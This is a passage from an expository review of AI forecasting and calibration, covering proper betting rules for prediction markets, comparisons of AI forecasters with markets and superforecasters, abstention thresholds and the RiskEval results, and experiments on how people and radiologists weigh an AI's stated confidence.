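A forecaster can also be less accurate than the market price and still make money. The contract from the start of this section is one of their examples. The forecaster's 90% is further from the true 60% than the price of $0.50 is, but buying the contract is still profitable. To profit from a yes-or-no contract, a trader only needs a probability that is on the same side of the price as the true probability.

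Their solution is to match the bet to the scoring rule on which the forecaster beats the market. They call this *proper betting*. For a yes-or-no contract with forecast p and price q, the number of contracts to buy is

- 2(p − q) for the Brier score;
- ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)) for the log score;
- (2p − 1)/√(p² + (1 − p)²), minus the same expression with q in place of p, for the spherical score, a third proper scoring rule.

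A negative number of contracts means a bet on "no". With a forecast of 90% and a price of $0.50, the three rules give 0.8, 2.2 and 0.88 contracts. A trader can multiply all their bets by the same amount, so only the bets' relative sizes matter. If a contract costs $0.05, for example, a trader buys ten times as many contracts at a forecast of 55% as at 10% under the Brier rule, and about four times as many under the log rule.

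Gu and colleagues prove that the expected profit from a proper bet has three parts:

expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss.

The score gap is how much better the forecast scores than the price. The divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price and is never negative. For the Brier score, it is (p − q)². The liquidity loss is the extra cost of a large order, which pushes up the price as it is filled. If the liquidity loss is no larger than the divergence, a forecaster who beats the market on the chosen score makes a profit on average.

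For the 90% forecast, the score gap is 0.1² − 0.3² = −0.08 and the divergence is 0.4² = 0.16. In a market with no liquidity loss, the expected profit is their sum, $0.08, which matches 0.8 contracts with an expected profit of $0.10 each. The forecaster is less accurate than the market and profits only because it disagrees with the market strongly and in the right direction. In the three-outcome example, the Brier bet involves selling A and C and buying B, for an expected profit of $0.14.

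Bet size matters even for yes-or-no contracts when there are several of them. Suppose ten contracts each cost $0.50. The forecaster states 55% for nine of them, whose true chance is 45%, and correctly states 90% for the tenth. This forecaster beats the market on the Brier score. Buying one of each contract loses $0.45 on the nine and gains $0.40 on the tenth, for an average total loss of $0.05. Under the Brier rule, the forecaster buys 0.1 of each of the nine and 0.8 of the tenth, and makes $0.275 on average. Gu and colleagues also prove that, when there are more than two outcomes, proper betting is essentially the only strategy with this guarantee.

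The guarantee covers average profit, not risk. On the contract at $0.50, a proper bettor with the 90% forecast earns four times as much on average as one with the calibrated 60%, because the bet is four times as large. But the bettor with the 90% forecast can still go broke, as a Kelly bettor does, if these bets are a large part of their wealth. Gu and colleagues leave risk to future work, so a trader who uses their rule has to decide separately how much money to put in.

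### Tests of proper betting

To test the rules, Gu and colleagues took 94,453 forecasts that 18 models had made about events on Kalshi and Polymarket. They simulated spending a fixed budget according to each betting rule, at the buying and selling prices of the time but without liquidity loss. For five of the better forecasters, sometimes with different prompts (marked B and C), the Brier rule produced these returns:

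| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3% |

The first three were more accurate than the market. GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market with either prompt, and its profit came entirely from divergence. The return with prompt C is too small to distinguish from zero.

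The gaps that Gu and colleagues report between Kelly's rule and the Brier rule imply that Kelly betting on the same forecasts lost the whole budget for four of the five models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Kelly betting earned over 1,200 percentage points more than the Brier rule, but the confidence interval on that difference runs into hundreds of millions of points, so the result depends on a few lucky bets. Gu and colleagues attribute Kelly's instability to its sensitivity to miscalibrated probabilities. Although these models beat or nearly match the market, their remaining errors were enough to ruin someone who bet by Kelly's rule.

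A good betting rule doesn't make a poor forecaster profitable, and most of the 18 models lost money. In another simulation, four artificial forecasters had the same Brier score, slightly worse than the market's, but disagreed with the market in different ways. Their losses under the Brier rule ranged from 30% to 77%. All four lost less under the log rule, but when the researchers made them slightly better than the market, all four earned more under the Brier rule. A trader who isn't sure of being more accurate than the market therefore has a reason to prefer the log rule.

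The researchers also traded with real money. For 26 days in April and May 2026, an agent based on Gemini 3 used the Brier rule on Kalshi, starting with $200. It made 236 trades in 129 markets and finished with $360.67, after paying $26.31 in fees. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80% to 24%. This shows the method can work with real prices and fees, at least on a small scale. One month of trading with $200 is too little to establish how profitable it is, and orders of that size barely move a price.

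### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

AI systems have quickly caught up with expert human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters with a team of ten professionals. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual professionals still hold the top four places when people and AI systems are ranked together.

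The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026. The accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difference in questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concludes that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind.

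A trader has to beat the market price to make money, so matching the experts is not enough. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, nearly all of them AI systems. On questions taken from prediction platforms, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A system from the company Cassi AI and the superforecasters' median came closest. The comparison is demanding because the forecasters were shown a price that was ten days older. But three quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard also did no better than copying that older price would have.

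Gu and colleagues' three market-beating models don't necessarily contradict this. They are among the best of 18 models, some tested with several prompts, and with that many attempts a few would look better than the market by luck. The questions also differ, and Prophet Arena's data suggest that models have their best chance against the market well before an event, when prices reflect less news. Stories of large profits are weaker evidence, because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports one company founder's claim that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

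### Calibration on real events

Measured calibration depends heavily on what information the models receive. With news and market prices, the five Prophet Arena models had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.07. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025), five models answered 300 Kalshi questions without search, and their ECE ranged from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.40 for GPT-5.2.

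The highest of these figures is probably too high. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a probability below 50% on only one of 300 questions, although "no" was the more common outcome, so it seems to have stated its confidence in whichever answer it gave. On that reading, its average confidence was 80% and its answers were right 65% of the time, a gap of 15 percentage points, which is still large. A trader who took the numbers as probabilities of "yes" would have bet on the wrong side of many contracts.

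A lack of information also limits accuracy. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave older Claude models only the question. The models' Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192 were only slightly better than the 0.216 from always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes".

The errors go in both directions. The four World Cup agents were underconfident about the teams they favoured, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.07 and 0.12. The favourites' unusually good results may partly explain this. Gemini had the best ECE of the four but the worst Brier score. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, finds in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that forecasting agents, like people, are sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

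An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04 would be excellent for most purposes, but Hu and Wu's limit on the resulting loss assumes bounded payoffs. A Kelly bettor's payoff is the logarithm of wealth, which has no lower bound. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, where a two-point error is enough to make a Kelly bettor's wealth shrink instead of grow.

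### The same forecast in a ranking or a policy choice

Suppose the AI gives a 90% chance of a disease outbreak, and the true chance is still 60%. A health ministry will open an emergency clinic if the chance is above 30%. It would open the clinic at either probability, so the error does no harm. If the threshold were 75%, the error would lead the ministry to open the clinic when it shouldn't, for a loss of 0.15 by the rule from the rain example.

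Miscalibration reduces a Kelly bettor's log growth by the same amount at any price, so no price makes it harmless. The loss is the difference between the log scores of the two forecasts, which is 0.31 here. At a price of $0.30, the calibrated bettor's log growth is +0.19 and the miscalibrated bettor's is −0.12, the same gap as at $0.50. The earlier section on screening described the log score as a weighted average over all thresholds. A Kelly stake changes with every change in the forecast, so it is exposed to all of those thresholds, whereas a single yes-or-no choice involves only one.

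A ministry that only ranks risks is safer still. If it can prepare for ten of fifty possible emergencies, it will choose the same ten however exaggerated the probabilities are, as long as they are in the right order. Traders can't rely on the order alone, because they need to know how far each probability is from the contract's price. Suppose one event has a true chance of 60% and a price of $0.58, and another has a true chance of 30% and a price of $0.15. A forecaster who states 90% and 20% has them in the right order, but the first contract then appears to offer an expected profit of $0.32 and the second $0.05. The true expected profits are $0.02 and $0.15.

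A single probability is rarely enough to make a policy choice. De Neufville points out that decision-makers also need to know what would make an outcome more or less likely. The ministry wants the chance of an outbreak both with and without the clinic. If the AI overstates both by 10 points, the difference between them is still right. If it overstates only one, the clinic may look useless or even harmful. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the problems that AI forecasters have yet to solve. They are also harder to recalibrate than bets, because the ministry will either open the clinic or not, and nobody will see what would have happened otherwise.

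## Models that decide for themselves whether to answer

In the uses described so far, a person or a fixed program acted on the AI's probability. A model that can reply "I don't know" uses its own probability to decide whether to answer. If it overestimates its chance of being right, it will answer questions that it should have declined.

### The abstention rule

Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer scores −λ and abstaining scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering scores on average

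p − (1 − p)λ = p(1 + λ) − λ.

This is at least 0, the score for abstaining, when

p ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the model should answer only when it is at least 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of 3, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. This is the same decision threshold as in earlier sections. If we divide the scores by 1 + λ, where λ is the penalty, a wrong answer loses λ/(1 + λ) and withholding a right one loses 1/(1 + λ), which add up to 1.

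As with the umbrella, overconfidence does harm only when the threshold lies between the stated probability and the true frequency. If a model states 95% for answers that are right 70% of the time, the threshold falls in that range when the penalty for a wrong answer is between about 2.3 and 19. At a penalty of 10, the model loses an average of 2.3 points per question by answering.

### RiskEval: raising the penalty changes little

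Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, used a test called RiskEval to check whether models follow this rule. They told ten models how answers would be scored, with penalties of up to 100, but did not tell them the threshold. The models could give an answer and a numerical confidence, or reply "ABSTAIN". They included smaller members of the GPT-5 and Gemini families and open models such as DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many academic fields).

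The models' confidence and rate of abstention both changed little as the penalty rose. Confidence should stay the same, since the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But a model should abstain far more often when the penalty is 100 than when it is 1. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers then imposed the rule from outside, by treating every answer with a stated confidence below the threshold as an abstention. These are some of the results for Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above:

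| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with own decisions | Score with the rule imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
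| Always abstaining | – | 0 | 0 |

The scores are divided by 1 + λ, so a model that answers every question scores its accuracy minus the threshold. The rule improved every model's score. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' confidence contains useful information that the models fail to act on.

### How much of the gain comes from answering less

A model that always abstained would outscore all ten models, even after the rule was imposed on them. GPT-5-nano gained 0.685 from the rule and would have gained 0.688 by always abstaining. When answering loses points on average, answering less often will raise the score, whatever the reason for abstaining. Abstaining on a random half of the questions would halve each model's losses without using its confidence.

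The gains also don't depend on how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Wang and colleagues measured this by discarding answers from least to most confident and averaging the accuracy of those that remained at each step. If confidence carries no information, this average equals the model's overall accuracy. For Gemini-3-Flash, the average was 53%, compared with an overall accuracy of about 39% (its average confidence minus its ECE). For GPT-4.1-mini, it was 5%, compared with about 7%, so its confidence didn't help in choosing which answers to keep. Yet GPT-4.1-mini gained about twice as much from the rule as Gemini-3-Flash.

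Another of their measures separates overconfidence from a failure to use confidence. It estimates how much a model's decisions would have lost it if its stated confidence had been accurate. For GPT-4.1-mini this loss was only 0.059, because its average confidence of 91% was close to the lowest of the thresholds. The rule gained the model 0.683 because the answers it removed were wrong far more often than their stated confidence implied. Most of GPT-4.1-mini's loss therefore came from overconfidence.

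GPT-5-nano's results support the researchers' conclusion better. Its average confidence was 51%, and it could only have scored −0.688 by answering at least 69% of the questions. Given its confidence levels, it should have abstained on many of them, and ignoring those levels would have lowered its score by 0.368 even if they had been accurate.

Some scores stay negative even with the rule imposed, which also shows a loss from miscalibration. If a model's confidence is calibrated, the answers that pass the threshold are right at least as often as the threshold requires, so the average score can't be below 0. The loss for Gemini-2.5-Flash is therefore at least 0.462, which would be about 5 points per question at a penalty of 10.

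Where models were better calibrated, the rule raised some of their scores slightly above 0. On GPQA Diamond, Gemini-3-Flash had an ECE of 0.07, and the rule raised its score at high penalties from −0.063 to +0.007. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano was underconfident. Its confidence averaged 81%, but about 97% of its answers were right, so the rule removed answers that were worth giving and lowered its score slightly, from 0.005 to 0.002.

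### Evidence that confidence drives abstention

Kumaran and colleagues came to a different conclusion in March 2026. They gave four models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and measured the models' confidence both from the probabilities of the answer options and by asking the models how confident they were. They then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, mostly those where its confidence had been low. Its recalibrated confidence from the first round predicted abstention much better than question difficulty or subject matter did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when this confidence was about 77%.

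The researchers also altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They measured how its activity differed between questions it was confident about and questions it was not, then added or subtracted that difference while it worked on new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence.

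This shows that something in the model's internal activity controls abstention, but it may not be confidence in the answer alone. The researchers chose the confident and unconfident cases by comparing the probability of the model's best answer with that of the abstention option, so the difference they added may have included a direct tendency to abstain.

In the last part of the study, the researchers told the four models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. All four abstained more often as this threshold rose, but they didn't follow the instruction exactly. At a recalibrated confidence of 80%, a model that followed it would start abstaining once the threshold passed 80%. DeepSeek was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of 76%, Qwen at 67%, Gemma at 54% and GPT-4o at 46%, so all four were more cautious than the instruction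 required at that level of confidence.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

The confidence that these models stated in words was poorly calibrated, but a correction fitted on 1,000 other questions almost eliminated the error:

| Model | ECE as stated | ECE after recalibration | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.56 |
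| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.60 |

Kumaran and colleagues summarise this as a fall from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032, although their table gives 0.001 for GPT-4o. The AUC did not change and was barely above 0.5, the level of random guessing. Confidence based on the probabilities of the answer options was more informative, with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.75.

Recalibration could still prevent large losses. GPT-4o answered 64% of the questions correctly when it could not abstain. Because its confidence had an AUC of 0.55, its recalibrated confidence would mostly be close to 64%. Under the abstention rule, it would answer nearly every question at a penalty of 1 and almost none at a penalty of 10. Answering every question at a penalty of 10 would score about −3 per question, so recalibration would avoid that loss even though it wouldn't identify any answers worth giving.

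### What could reconcile the two studies

Most of Kumaran and colleagues' evidence is about which questions a model leaves unanswered, while RiskEval measures how many. Confidence can determine which questions a model skips even if the penalty has no effect on how many it skips.

GPT-4o's decisions in the free-choice experiment would also have scored badly under a high penalty. It answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, which at a penalty of 10 averages −1.04 per question. That is better than −3 but worse than abstaining every time. Its confidence influenced its decisions, but it answered too often for a penalty that high.

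Only the experiment with stated thresholds directly contradicts RiskEval, and the two studies gave their models different instructions. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold as a percentage and described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice. Wang and colleagues stated a penalty, which the models had to convert into a threshold, and their prompt asked for "your best answer" whatever the penalty. That wording may have encouraged the models to answer.

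Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly affect how often a model abstains. With the threshold instruction that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also excluded a Llama model from their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions when given a free choice. Their results therefore show that some models can act on their confidence with a suitable prompt, but not that models usually do.

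A model's stated confidence may also reflect something other than its chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes a later experiment in which models answered a question and stated their confidence before they knew that they could withdraw the answer. The models then decided whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". In nearly every comparison, stated confidence predicted this decision better than whether the answer was right, by up to 0.26 in AUC. The pattern also appeared in four reasoning models on question sets that included Humanity's Last Exam. Stated confidence can therefore be closely linked to a model's decisions and still be a poor guide to whether it should answer.

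### Stating the penalty in evaluations

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models hallucinate because training and evaluation reward guessing. They extended the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

Part of their explanation concerns the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word. A birthday that appears only once in the training data follows no pattern that would help the model get it right. In their simplified mathematical setting, if 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model will make up at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. Later training can teach it to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this.

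A test that measures only accuracy gives 0 for both a wrong answer and no answer. The penalty for a wrong answer and the confidence threshold for answering are therefore both 0, so a model should always guess to maximize its score. Of ten popular evaluations that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave very little.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and left the rest unanswered. OpenAI's older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. The older model got more questions right, but GPT-5-mini scores higher if a correct answer earns one point, an unanswered question earns zero, and a wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points.

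They propose keeping existing tests but stating the scoring in each question, which they call an *open rubric*. The rubric can state either a penalty for wrong answers or an equivalent reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. When there is no penalty, the question includes an instruction to make a best guess. With this instruction, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of questions unanswered, down from 63.2%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%.

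GPT-5-mini is also one of the models whose abstention rate hardly changed in RiskEval. It can evidently change that rate when told plainly what to do, which supports the idea that RiskEval's wording contributed to the result.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four larger models, all of which now have successors. They stated thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, and in all cases but one the models abstained more as the threshold rose. They also tried a simple check, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. These are the scores at a penalty of 1, or a threshold of 50%:

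| Model | Scoring not stated | Scoring stated | Scoring stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Telling the models how they would be scored helped every model, and so did the check. But when the researchers didn't tell them and measured only accuracy, the check lowered every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have rejected the check.

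At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below 0 without the check, although they had been told how they would be scored. At a penalty of 9, a score below 0 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence. Another possible explanation is that the models failed to apply the threshold. The researchers didn't ask for the models' confidence, so it isn't possible to tell from the scores which explanation is correct.

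Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has limits. Users rarely say how bad a wrong answer would be, so a model that adjusts well to stated penalties may still have a poor default when nobody states one. Developers can also build such penalties into training rewards, but they would still have to choose the default. A test that doesn't state its scoring could measure whether a model, without being told, treats a wrong answer about a lift's capacity as worse than one about an acronym.

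A model could instead answer every question with a calibrated probability, and each user could apply their own threshold. Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error doesn't measure how often a model makes things up. A model that always gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence has an expected calibration error of zero. Someone who follows the abstention rule would disregard all its answers and lose nothing, but someone who believes the answers despite the stated confidence would be wrong every time.

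## What people do with an adviser's own stated confidence

A calibrated probability helps users only if they notice it and give it the right weight. In most experiments they gave it too little.

### Confidence that people infer from wording

Chatbots rarely display a probability, so users have to judge a model's confidence from its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. They put multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and trivia questions to a small version of GPT-4o, all now several generations old. They calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Then 122 people read the questions with the models' answers and explanations, but not the models' confidence, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

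| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the models' explanations could tell them apart only slightly better than by guessing. These readers also overestimated the answers' accuracy. For GPT-3.5, their estimates had an expected calibration error of about 0.29.

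The choice of questions may account for part of that error. To cover the whole range of confidence, the researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right. Someone with an accurate idea of the model's usual performance would have overestimated it here. But this doesn't explain why people were so poor at ranking the answers.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. People trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

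The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "not sure" when its probability was low. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and ranked the answers better than in the first experiment.

Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer, out of four options, a 40% chance. It gives none of the others a higher chance, so someone with no knowledge of the subject should choose the model's answer however unsure the model is. Participants did so 82% of the time. When they chose something else, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer was right in 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful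 to people who can look it up, ask an expert or leave the question blank.

### A confidence score that changes no answers

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested the effect of showing uncertainty to people who could check the answers. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a small version of GPT-4o, four right and four wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before choosing between two options. Everyone saw the same text, but one group saw no uncertainty, a second saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw shading on the words to which the model had given a low probability.

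| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 4.25 |
| One score | 66% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Score for each step | 67% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73% | 65% | 4.16 |

The single score had no significant effect on agreement or accuracy, though people did notice it, since it lowered their confidence in their own answers. People may still have agreed more when the AI was confident and less when it was unsure, which could leave average agreement about the same. But if the scores had been informative, that tendency should have raised accuracy.

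The scores may not have been informative. The researchers balanced the questions by correctness and level of uncertainty, and did not select answers for the quality of their scores. If a score hardly indicates which answers are right, people lose little by ignoring it.

The more detailed displays changed behaviour but not accuracy. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. When people saw a score for each step, they clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty, and they searched the web less. The researchers suggest that the diagram helped people judge the answer without outside sources. A display that replaces checking needs to be at least as informative as the checks. The displays also differed in design and in the method used to estimate uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only cause.

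A stated probability neither harms nor helps people who ignore it. Suppose someone gives the AI's probability a weight of w and their own estimate a weight of 1 − w. A 20-point error in the AI's probability then moves their final estimate by 20w points, which is 10 points at a weight of one half. At a weight of zero, the error doesn't change their final estimate, and neither does correcting it. Because people may have ignored the score, a trial in which a miscalibrated score does no harm doesn't prove that the score is good enough, and a trial in which a calibrated score doesn't help doesn't prove that calibration is useless.

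People can ignore the score and still follow the advice. The people who saw a single score agreed with more than half of the wrong answers.

### Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities

Experts don't necessarily use an AI's probabilities well either. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists stated the probability of each abnormality and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. For some patients they also saw the clinical history, the probabilities from an AI that used only the X-ray, or both. Most of the abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the pooled judgment of five specialists.

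The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's probabilities and the radiologists' own reached 0.88, so each contained information that the other lacked. Yet seeing the AI's probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The average distance between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they were not ignoring the numbers. Seeing the AI's probabilities made them more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

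Agarwal and colleagues explain this by estimating how the radiologists combined the two sources. In terms of odds, p/(1 − p), the model that fits best is

final odds = (AI's likelihood ratio)^0.26 × (own odds)^0.88.

The likelihood ratio is the AI's odds for this patient divided by the odds for an average patient. If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, both exponents should be 1, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight.

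The radiologists also treated the AI's number as new evidence, although it came partly from the same X-ray they had just read. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 40% chance, while the AI estimates 30%. If both estimates rest mainly on the shadow, the AI's lower figure is a reason for the radiologist to lower theirs a little. But 30% is above the 15% average, and gives a likelihood ratio of 2.4. A radiologist who treats it as new evidence therefore raises their estimate, to 47% with the estimated exponents. With both exponents at 1, they would raise it to 62%, so persuading this radiologist to trust the AI more would make the mistake worse.

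When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than they did without it. They would have given lower ones if they had combined it ideally with their own assessment. Better calibrating the AI would not correct this mistake, because the radiologists would still count the same evidence twice.

A low weight also reduces the effect of the AI's errors. If the AI states 90% when it should state 70%, its odds are 3.9 times too high. With an exponent of 0.26, the radiologist's final odds are only 1.4 times too high. A radiologist who would have ended at 50% if the AI had stated 70% ends at 59% instead.

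### Following the number where it misleads

Psychologists use the term *anchoring* for people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen, even if it is uninformative. A good forecast deserves some weight, so moving towards an AI's probability is not in itself evidence of anchoring. Anchoring also doesn't explain why the radiologist in the example moved from 40% up to 47%, since it would have moved the estimate down towards 30%.

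One part of the radiology experiment tested whether this influence lasts. Thirty-three radiologists read the same patients in four sessions at least two weeks apart, and saw the AI's probabilities in only some of the sessions. Their estimates moved towards the AI's when they could see its probabilities, but not when they had seen them only in an earlier session.

Other data suggest that people follow an AI's stated confidence even when it is misleading. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, analysed 15,063 judgments from 471 people in four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing from census data whether someone had a high income. People stated their confidence before and after seeing the AI's. The higher the AI's confidence, the more they raised their own, whatever their initial confidence.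 In three of the tasks, however, higher AI confidence sometimes went with a lower actual frequency of the predicted outcome.

This is direct evidence that people didn't ignore the stated confidence, but it isn't clear evidence that they anchored on it. The participants had heard that the AI was 80% accurate, so they had a good reason to follow it, and they had no way to know where it was misleading. Separating anchoring from reasonable trust requires changing the stated confidence while keeping everything else the same, as some experiments do.

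People may also use confidence scores only to tell confident answers from doubtful ones, which requires discrimination but not calibration. That would explain the result of an experiment by Cao and colleagues, cited in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026), in which people benefited from seeing confidence scores whether or not the scores were calibrated.

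### A calibrated number that doesn't fit the person's own confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that even a careful person with a perfectly calibrated AI can make avoidable mistakes if they follow a seemingly sensible rule. Under this rule, a person who would act at certain levels of the AI's confidence and their own would also act when either is higher.

Suppose a doctor wants to treat patients who are more than 50% likely to have a disease. The doctor has either low or high confidence that a patient has it, and the AI states a probability.

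| AI's stated probability | Doctor's confidence | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Low | 400 | 40 |
| 50% | Low | 100 | 80 |
| 50% | High | 100 | 20 |
| 90% | High | 400 | 360 |

The AI is calibrated, since 100 of the 200 patients to whom it gives a 50% probability have the disease. The doctor's confidence is also a good guide overall, because the disease is present in 76% of patients when that confidence is high and 24% when it is low. But among the patients to whom the AI gives 50%, the disease is less common when the doctor's confidence is high. This could happen if the doctor's high confidence comes from a cough that usually indicates the disease but has a different cause in patients with a certain kind of X-ray.

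For these 200 patients, the best policy is to treat only those about whom the doctor has low confidence, which leads to 40 mistakes. A doctor who uses their own confidence to break the tie does the opposite and makes 160. Treating all 200 or none leads to 100 mistakes, the fewest possible under the common-sense rule.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a person who follows the rule rational, but a doctor who had this table would have good reason to break the rule. The table would be hard to discover, because the doctor would have to keep a separate record for every combination of the two confidence levels and then accept that the patients they feel less sure about are more likely to be ill.

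An AI's confidence is *human-aligned* if the true frequency of the outcome never falls when either the AI's confidence or the person's rises and the other doesn't fall. Some policy that follows the common-sense rule is then optimal. If the frequency can fall, but by at most a small amount α in nearly all cases, some such policy is still close to optimal. With a decision threshold of c and penalties that add up to 1, its expected loss per decision is at most α(1 + c/2) more than the best policy's.

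One way to achieve alignment is *multicalibration*, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the AI would output 80% instead of 50% when the doctor's confidence is low and 20% when it is high. A doctor who took these numbers at face value would make only the 40 unavoidable mistakes. But the system would need the doctor's confidence before giving its own, and developers would need enough past cases at each level of the doctor's confidence.

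The four tasks give only limited support for the theory. In this table, the largest violation is the biggest fall in true frequency where the theory requires none, and the other columns give the AUC:

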